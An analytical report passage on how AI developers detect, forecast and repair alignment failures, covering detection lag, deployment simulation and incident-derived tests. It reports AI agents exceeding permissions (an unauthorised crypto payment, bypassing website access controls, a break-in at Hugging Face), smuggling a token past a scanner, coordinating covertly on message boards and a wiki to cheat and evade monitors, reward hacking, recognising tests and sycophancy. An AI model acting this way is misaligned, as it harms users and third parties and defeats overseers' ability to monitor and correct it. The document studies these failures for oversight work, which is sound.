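Each of these six conflicts can come early, midway or late in the task, which makes 18 combinations. The GitHub incident belongs with the release guide, late in the task. Publishing was hard to undo. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

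Within each combination, a program varies everything else, such as the job, the tools and the wording. An evaluator independent of the deployment monitor records whether the model obeyed the user, pointed out the conflict or did neither. If the model now behaves well whenever the conflict comes early but still fails in a fifth of the scenarios where it comes late, the developer knows that the repair is partial and where to add training data. Hollander would check the next repair with new scenarios from the weak combinations and look for combinations that have become worse.

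A map like this can distinguish a narrow fix from a broad one, at least for the features it includes. It would probably have shown the narrowness of the method that Chen and colleagues found by training against one prompt-injection benchmark, which barely helped on a second and did harm on a third. Testing this way also takes longer than replaying a handful of incidents. At 30 sessions per combination, the small map needs 540 sessions, and a combination with no failures could still have a true failure rate of roughly one in ten. The conflict comes late in 180 of those sessions, and each of these could take days to run. Adding a fourth feature with three values would triple the total if the developer tested every combination equally.

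A more basic limitation is that somebody has to think of the features. The map includes position in the task because OpenAI noticed that its models forgot instructions over long sessions. Before that, a sensible map might have left it out. Hollander suggests reading the models' own explanations of what they treated as an obstacle, which could reveal features nobody had listed. In another Foretellix post, he calls his proposal for alignment "a methodology import argument, not a result", and that seems right. The method has a long record with chips and vehicles, but he has not yet shown that a coverage map leads to better repairs of a language model.

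### What code repair can and cannot teach

Software developers have long known that a repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such repairs by seven AI coding agent systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They gave the agents two kinds of security task: writing secure versions of unsafe code and fixing known vulnerabilities in real projects. They first checked that each patch was valid code and passed the available functional tests. They then ran a security scanner and applied a scoring rule that looks for dangerous combinations, such as outside input reaching a system command, and reviewed the flagged patches by hand.

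Of 1,030 runs, 170 (16.5%) produced a patch that passed the ordinary checks but was confirmed to have left or created a vulnerability. The share among patches that passed is probably higher, because the 1,030 runs include some whose patches failed those checks. The agent left out a necessary protection in about half of the 170 cases, introduced a new weakness in 31%, and provided an inadequate defence in 21%.

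In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, which let an attacker insert other commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but it kept the unsafe call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input. Some of the systems also had an AI reviewer, which did not stop the bad patches in the confirmed cases. GPT-4o-mini is old and weak by current standards, so the 16.5% is poor evidence about today's agents. The way the tests failed is still relevant because a stronger agent can also pass tests that include no hostile input.

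Security tests closely resemble the tests used in model training. A security test with harmless inputs is like a set of replays that never varies the source of an instruction, because an easy change can pass either one without fixing the cause of the failure.

The repairs are less alike. A reviewer can read a software patch and see that the unsafe call is still there, but a model with billions of parameters has no comparable line to read. Removing the apparent cause may not help either. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour from a model's training data often works surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, blackmail disappeared if a different model wrote the answers, but not if the researchers dropped the prompts altogether.

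Training a model has one advantage over patching software. Patching one function doesn't fix the same mistake in another program, whereas training Claude on a few million tokens of ethical advice changed its behavior in situations the advice didn't cover. A small amount of data can therefore fix a failure broadly, but training can also have unintended effects in situations nobody tests.

### Could training against incidents teach concealment?

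The most serious worry is that repeated repair teaches models to hide their faults. Training against a test rewards any change that stops the evaluator from seeing the failure. The model may stop misbehaving, learn to recognise tests, or misbehave in ways the evaluator misses. If all three score equally well, the training does not favour the first.

Keeping only the fixes that pass makes this worse. Suppose automated researchers try 100 fixes, of which 20 remove the fault, 5 only teach the model to behave in tests, and 75 fail. Fixes that hide the fault are 5% of the attempts but 20% of the 25 that pass. A held-out audit can catch these hidden cases. If it catches four of the five, one remains among 21 apparent successes, or just under 5%. But if the developer keeps revising the fix until it passes the audit, the audit becomes another test to train against and will catch fewer hidden cases.

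Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the worry is realistic. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts how the model appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, until researchers realised that it recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests. That training may have helped it to recognise tests, but the coincidence alone doesn't establish this, because the model may have learned to do so in another way, such as from public descriptions of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against that possibility in their experiments by using models whose original training predated the publication of the blackmail scenarios.

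An auditor who suspects that a model recognised the test can check by steering it, which means altering its internal activity while it runs, in order to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. If misbehaviour then rises, the good score depended at least partly on recognition. Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the experiment as its motivating example.

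Another tool translates a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal state in text and another to reconstruct the state from that text. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. AI auditors with the tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

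These results partly support the reply that audits can reveal concealment. A model that silently recognises a test may behave just as well outside one, so detecting this recognition does not show that the model is hiding anything. Audits that rely on conversation and written reasoning are also becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

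It would help to know whether training against incidents makes concealment more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait spread. Applying this method to test recognition could show whether incident-derived tests contribute to concealment.

Developers can also watch for a simpler sign, which is whether a model still announces its violations. When OpenAI's long-horizon model split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, it told the user what it was doing and why. Training that punished such episodes might remove the explanation and leave the behaviour. Hollander proposes giving each new generation of models a matched set of scenarios and recording what share of its violations it announces. Suppose a model announces eight of the ten violations it commits in 100 sessions,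 and after training it commits four in 100 sessions and announces none. The failure rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of silent violations has doubled from two to four.

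## How are unanticipated failures found, and how long does it take?

Before a developer can write a test for an unanticipated failure, the failure must occur, somebody must notice that something is wrong, and the developer must recognise that it has no test for this kind of failure. Detection lag is the time from the first occurrence to this recognition. It can include waiting for the failure to recur, because a developer that examines only some of its records may not see the failure until it has happened many times.

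A simple calculation separates the delay due to rarity from the delay due to unexamined records. Suppose a system runs n sessions a day and the failure occurs in a share p of them. The developer examines a share c of all sessions, and when an examined session contains the failure, it spots the failure with probability r. On average:

days until the failure first occurs = 1 / (n × p)

days until somebody notices it = 1 / (n × p × c × r)

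If a failure occurs in one session per million and there are 100,000 sessions a day, it will first occur after about 10 days. If the developer examines 1% of sessions and spots the failure half the time, noticing it will take about 2,000 days. Examining every session with the same accuracy would cut that to 20 days. Real failures occur less regularly than this estimate assumes, especially when agents pick up bad behavior from one another. The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to understand a failure once someone notices it.

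A developer can shorten the wait for a rare failure only by running more sessions or by provoking the failure in a test. It can reduce the number of unexamined records by putting more resources into examining them. If unexamined records cause most of the lag, the speed of discovery depends much less on the pace of deployment than the bottleneck argument assumes.

A company can start repairing a failure as soon as it knows what happened, even if it hasn't disclosed the failure publicly. Late disclosure does delay outsiders, such as other developers who might look for the same failure. News reports often give only the date of disclosure, which makes the detection lag look longer than it was.

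### Three days to recognise sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The offline tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time without building a test for it into the release process. It chose to rely on the good test results despite the testers' unease, and later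 called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Recognition therefore came three days after the general release began. The full lag was somewhat longer, because users in the A/B test had already seen the behaviour, and OpenAI does not give a date for that test. This is still very quick. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could see the flattery in the replies, so rarity caused almost none of the delay.

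Before the release, the testers had noticed something but could not say what it was. The A/B test was badly suited to identifying it because its measures included how often users gave a reply a thumbs-up. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI now thinks can favour agreeable answers. Because the test relied on the same ratings, the behaviour that OpenAI needed to catch was likely to improve the results.

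The repair was fast partly because OpenAI could go back to an older model without training anything. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. So one of the best-known alignment failures in a released product gives little evidence that discovery is slow, at least for failures that are common and visible to users. Staff can sometimes find failures in place of the public, as they did when OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved during limited internal use. But when agents misbehave during training or evaluation, there may be no user watching.

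### Months to find incidents from June

OpenAI has published a page of AI incidents since September 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 by 16 October. The four newest additions all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

In one of these, on 26 June, a model under test made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI discovered this in September, between 67 and 96 days later. In another June case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether their actions were allowed or ethical, so anyone who read the records at the time would have had good reason to investigate.

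An automated grader assessed the work of the model that took the hospital data. It marked some responses correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring for misalignment to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of this traffic was not monitored before.

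The most recent case on the page happened on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. Wider monitoring may well have helped, but the latest lags would look short even if nothing had improved, because a page read in mid-October cannot include an October incident that will take three months to find.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, that OpenAI had lacked the controls to catch these incidents and that its models had become more capable faster than it expected. The first explanation concerns noticing, and the second may also concern recognition if people were still looking for the kinds of misbehaviour they knew from weaker models.

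The same article describes a new disclosure procedure under which OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with longer for complex cases that involve other organisations. Any employee can report a suspected case, which could help with detection, but the deadlines apply only after someone has reported one. For some older cases, the disclosure date can be a misleading guide to how long detection took. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI disclosed a behaviour in September whose earliest example dated from October 2025. Detection took at most eleven months, and may have taken far less.

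### Noticed in May, recognised in July

The months before the break-in at Hugging Face show that people can notice a problem without recognizing its significance. OpenAI's August account dates the first warning sign to 12 May 2026, when an agent in training used an internal software repository to leave a note for other agents. The agents were meant to work separately, but over the next few weeks they turned the repository into a message board and found a way to use it to reach the internet.

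An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that the repository stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the repository, which happened to delete the messages. OpenAI then resumed its evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, which they used to coordinate the break-in.

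A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected them to the intrusion that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed on 16 July. Of the 68 days between the first note and the alert, noticing the problem took about two weeks and recognizing what it was took at least seven. In the July repair, the security team treated the outage as an infrastructure problem before understanding it, so the agents still tended to communicate when the evaluations restarted.

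OpenAI later searched the old training records with its latest monitors and found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. A monitor run on the same records in June, without instructions to look for message boards, might have missed the evidence. In the formula, examining every record raises c to 1, but r can stay close to zero for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

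### Who noticed the wiki first?

Another group of OpenAI's agents used a public website in much the same way. They made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, sharing ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them and to avoid human monitors, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

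The site's moderator was the first person known to have noticed. The software developer Simon Willison summarises the timeline from the outside researchers' report. Agents posted test links on a different wiki on 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May. The moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the edits stopped on 22 June, but the moderator was still cleaning up five weeks later.

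The moderator had noticed within nine days of the agents' arrival, without special tools. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, a strong clue, but the moderator of a small wiki could hardly be expected to diagnose an alignment failure at an AI company. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, made the connection in late August, without a tip-off, while searching the open web for unauthorised agent activity (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

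OpenAI has not said when it discovered the agents. The researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and they infer that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI took about six weeks to detect them, counting from the first test post. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, which fits a lag of six weeks but also one of up to about three months. Stan's headline is therefore a little too strong. No public evidence shows that a monitoring system caught the agents, but something may have alerted OpenAI in June.

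The lag may also have begun earlier than first thought. Further searching found traces of agents on 12 more websites. Fortune (2026) reports that some of this activity predated the period the researchers first studied, and that they believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it considered it similar to misalignment it had already described publicly. That is defensible, since the company had reported agents using the internet in unintended ways. But how broadly a company defines a known kind of failure affects what it tests for next. If staff file thousands of messages between agents under "unintended internet use", they may see no need to test whether agents will organise themselves, and such organising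 turned out to be central to the Hugging Face incident.

### Rarity or unexamined records?

For the cases whose dates are reasonably clear, the main causes of delay were as follows.

| Case | First known occurrence | First to notice | Recognised by the developer | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 (general release) | Testers, before release | 27 April | Testers could not say what was wrong |
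| Message board inside OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | An OpenAI team, late May | 19–20 July | Staff did not grasp what they had seen |
| Wiki | 11 May 2026 | The wiki's moderator, 2 June | Unknown, perhaps by 22 June | OpenAI did not notice, or was slow to |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, September | September | Probably unexamined records |

Rarity explains little of the delay in any of these cases. The sycophancy was widespread, and the two groups of agents left messages for weeks. The payment may have happened only once, but a record of it existed from the first day. The first occurrence also seems to have come early, at least for the message board inside OpenAI. The company began the relevant training runs during May and June, and the first note appeared on 12 May.

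*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation organisation METR, catalogues 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had applied it.

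That conclusion rests only on incidents that somebody had caught, because METR could not include any others. Its catalogue would omit an agent that successfully erased its tracks, or a failure that happens once in a hundred million sessions and has not happened yet. The cases show that unexamined records account for much of the delay in discovering the failures developers know about so far, but we can't use them to determine how many rarer failures are still to come, some of which could be the most serious.

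Even so, the finding weakens the simplest form of the bottleneck argument. Most of these failures happened on OpenAI's own systems, in tests and training runs, so it could find them before wide deployment. It could have found many of them sooner by examining more of its records. The remaining question is whether AI can examine so many records and recognise a problem that nobody has described to it.

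### Using AI to examine real conversations

OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT several months before the incidents of May and June. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they do not know why. For example, someone asking for advice may grow more discouraged without complaining about the answers.

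AI judges first searched past conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. They then considered whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT might have caused the change, and quoted the evidence. Finally, they grouped similar cases to find patterns. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

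The judges found a variety of failures. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only after the user ran the code and came back to complain, so checking ChatGPT's answer alone could easily have missed it.

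Stronger models were better judges in an offline test that Sheahan built from real conversations and people's deliberate attempts to provoke failures. Human experts rated how serious each problem was. GPT-5 was better than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than its predecessor o1. The stronger models' severity ratings were also closer to the experts'. The judges could describe known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the conversations, without being told what to expect. This is a useful check, although finding known differences is easier than finding new ones.

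A doubled violation rate improves a search only modestly. Suppose the user's sentiment worsens in one conversation out of ten, and these conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. They would still contain only 18% of all violations. A developer can use the signal to decide what to examine first, but would still have to examine the remaining conversations to find the other 82%.

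A search for unhappy users would also miss some important failures. Many users enjoyed the flattery of April 2025, at least at first, so this would be a poor way to find a model that pleases people too much. The June incidents happened in tests without users. For agents working alone, a judge has to look at their actions and written reasoning. That may become harder as models' written reasoning reveals less, which is already happening with GPT-6 Astra.

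Sheahan's method automates noticing and part of recognition, but the failure still has to happen first, and in this case it has to affect a real person. Sheahan does not report how soon after a conversation the judges examined it. If a developer ran the judges every day, the lag for a common failure could fall to about a day, plus the time people need to decide whether a cluster of complaints is new.

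Outsiders can search in a similar way, using what people post. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations shared on X. They identified 698 incidents of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Some of these behaviours had previously appeared only in experiments.

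The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase, though wider use of agents could explain part of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that conventional incident databases rely heavily on news stories and may take days, weeks or months to add a report, whereas a post can be available within minutes. Their approach still depends on a user noticing something odd and choosing to share it, so it could not have found the cryptocurrency payment, which happened inside OpenAI.

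### What one operator's records show

The most detailed evidence on how failures are found comes from a much smaller system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu, an independent researcher, operates himself. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing daily summaries, and messages him the results. It has more than 4,000 software tests and 827 other automatic checks.

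Wu wrote full reports on 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong but the checks showed no problem. Many were ordinary software faults, but some came close to alignment failures. In one, an error message got into the material for a daily summary. The model treated it as news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist (the real break-in came later), and every automatic test passed.

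People discovered about 70% of these silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing, for example, that a summary looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu set aside half an hour each week to look at the output as an ordinary user would, and continued to find more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu estimates that detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair, which is the most direct support here for the view that discovery is the slow step. But he included only failures that had stayed hidden for a while, which was bound to make the ratio high. In the 60-day case, the operator also knew something was wrong for part of that time, because he spent several weeks ruling out six wrong explanations for why a backup to an external drive kept failing. The computer was also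 blocking the diagnostic tools, and he had taken their empty results to mean that nothing was wrong.

Halfway through, Wu checked how useful his audits had been for the first 15 incidents. The audits in place beforehand would have fully caught none and given some warning of two. The checks he added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). In 12 of the 15, the audit had failed because nobody had thought of that type of problem. This is what one would expect of incident-derived tests, which are good at stopping known failures from coming back but do very little to reveal new ones.

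Wu then tried to automate his own reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a detector with five rules, each based on a past incident. One rule flags error codes in text meant for the user, and another flags confidently worded claims from weak sources. When a rule flags text, an AI judge examines it and must quote its evidence exactly. The rules caught all six examples of known patterns and raised no false alarms on four sound outputs, but they caught none of four new patterns.

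The last result is weaker than it looks because Wu chose the four new examples for not being covered by any rule, which made a score of zero almost inevitable. The AI judge normally sees a text only after it triggers a rule, so it had no chance to find them. With only four examples, a detector that catches about half of all new patterns could also score zero by chance. The experiment shows the limits of rules copied from old incidents, but it does not measure how well a strong model would do if it read everything, as Sheahan's judges did on a much larger scale.

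Of 24 incidents that Wu classified for this second study, 16 had left no trace in anything the user received, so even a perfect reader would have missed them. A job that never runs or a backup that fails silently produces no text to judge.

The same pattern continued after the detector went live. It flagged nothing from late July to early October. In August, Wu noticed in a routine nightly report that the system had invented a label for how reliable a source was and had given a social media post a better rating than it deserved. The detector had missed both mistakes. He wrote a rule that catches them the same day. In September, he discovered that two jobs had been saving notes without their contents for about five months while reporting success each time. He found the 327 empty notes only because he was checking something else and saw a zero where he expected a positive number.

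All of this evidence comes from one system and one operator, and the samples are so small that a few more incidents could change the percentages. Wu and Claude classified the failures, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Claude also helped build the system and write both papers. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. A company with millions of customers has many more people looking at the output, but it may have nobody who knows what each job is supposed to produce.

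More recently, Wu has found problems by examining the checks instead of the output. For each check, he asks what it would report if the thing it covers had already failed. A program that verified a log would have reported no problem even if someone had deleted the whole log. A weekly monitor described in the documentation had never been switched on. He found several of these weaknesses before they had caused any visible failure.

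## How many new failures can be found before release?

A developer could find a new model's failures before release if it could see how the model would behave in ordinary use. *Deployment simulation* tries to show this by giving an unreleased model past conversations to see how it would have answered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well this works for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

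### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit reads these replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds anything new to the list, settles the instructions for an AI grader, and counts how often each kind occurs. The rate in the replays is its forecast of the rate in use.
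5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, which shows how far off the forecasts were.

Most safety tests start from a failure somebody has in mind. Replays start from whatever people asked, so they can reveal a failure where nobody would have thought to look. But only the third step looks for new failures, and most of the evidence concerns the fourth, which measures failures the developer already knows about.

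The new model writes only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result is reassuring about the rates of known failures, but it is weaker evidence about failures that develop gradually as a user and a model respond to each other over many turns.

### How good are the forecasts?

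The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims that the model had finished its work. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover fairly ordinary chat.

They first asked whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more common. OpenAI's usual test for this uses real prompts that earlier models answered badly. The two methods can be compared in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six errors were on extremism, where it predicted no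 change because no model failed any of the prompts. The gap was narrower over all 27 cases, with the simulation right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. These are five of the 20 for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
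| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose instead. The median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

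A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which made the assumption hard to beat. Eleven kinds did change at least 1.5-fold, and the simulation was closer on eight of them. Williams and colleagues put some weight on this result, reasonably, since developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can tell before release which rates will change that much, so a developer would have to use all the forecasts, including the inaccurate ones.

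The GPT-5.4 figures are also not strictly pre-release forecasts. The team registered a first set in March, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI changed the simulation so much after the next release, GPT-5.5, that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the outcomes.

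### Calculator hacking

The evidence on discovery consists of one failure, which OpenAI named *calculator hacking* and counts as a form of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to do arithmetic with its web browsing tool while behaving as though it had carried out a search. This did little harm, but it was new, and it was more common in GPT-5.1 than any other misbehaviour OpenAI tracked.

OpenAI did not find calculator hacking by simulation before release. Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations, with GPT-5.1 writing the replies, and their audit of those replies picked out the behaviour. They conclude that the audit would have found it in time. That is probably right, although they already knew about the failure, and they call the evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

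It is also the only new kind of misalignment that they know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. New failures in ordinary chat may therefore be rare, perhaps one in several releases. But the search for new failures after release relied on a similar automated audit, so both counts could omit kinds of failure that such audits cannot detect.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 is more worrying. The simulation put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 with GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rates. For the worst forecasts, including this one, most of the error also appeared in this replay, so it came from the simulated environment and had little to do with using old conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest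 remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Williams and colleagues regard this as good news, because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They say they have since dealt with what they suspect was the main cause, a difference between the simulation software and the software that serves users. But this kind of error matters more for discovery than for forecasting. Suppose calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4 and the developer had audited 200,000 replays. There would have been about 70 examples to find at the real rate, but only three or four at the simulated rate, which would be easy to miss.

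OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, it would be sensible to wait for the rate measured in real use before concluding that the behaviour has gone.

### Tests that look like tests

Another advantage of replays is that a model has trouble telling them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

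These figures show how recognisable the tests are to a model that is asked about them. They don't show how often GPT-5.2 noticed while it was working. For that, the team searched its written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
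| Evaluations for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |

The team also counted *metagaming*, which means any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded, including thoughts about what an evaluator might like. It appeared in 62% of the scheming runs and 76% of the reward hacking runs, compared with about 0.1% of real and simulated conversations.

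A model that suppresses a failure when it recognises a test is therefore more likely to show that failure in a replay. This may not last, because a later model might notice, for instance, that the earlier replies in a conversation do not sound like its own.

### How many conversations would it take?

If a failure occurs in a share f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

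1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a small fraction f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is close to 1 − e^(−fn). A developer therefore needs roughly 3/f conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means about 30 million replays, and a run of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its own experiments can practically study at about one in 200,000 messages.

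A failure can appear once in an audit and go unrecognised. To work out what their audit could rule out, Williams and colleagues assumed it would detect any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. A 95% chance of ten appearances takes about 16/f conversations, or 160 million for the one-in-10-million failure. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. If their assumption holds, any new kind of misalignment in that traffic affected fewer than about three conversations in 100,000.

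Public use reaches such numbers very quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 50 times in the first week. The developer might not notice any of them, but to produce even a few before release, it would have had to pay for tens of millions of replays.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the bias. This could greatly reduce the number of replays needed. Suppose 1% of conversations account for 90% of a failure. The failure is then 90 times as common in that 1% as it is overall, so about 330,000 replays drawn from it would find as many cases as 30 million drawn from all conversations. But it is hard to choose the right 1% before anyone knows what the failure is. When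 Sheahan searched past ChatGPT conversations for worsening mood, that signal only about doubled the rate of violations.

### What old conversations cannot contain

More computing can lower the sampling limit, but it can't reveal a failure that no past conversation would provoke. When a model gains a new ability or tool, people start asking for things that don't appear in the record. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence that the method is robust to a sudden change in what models can do.

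Old requests can still expose new behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed users' 2023 and 2024 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using GPT-5.1 instead. Calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the one in real use. The requests were ordinary enough to trigger a habit that the much later model had picked up in training.

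OpenAI's long-horizon model is a harder case. A replay could have tested the model on a restriction that had stopped an earlier one, and might well have shown that the new model kept trying. But the replay could hardly have shown what the model would do many hours later, because the old sessions ended long before that point.

Agents are also harder to test than chat models, because an agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the agent's commands, working from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex.

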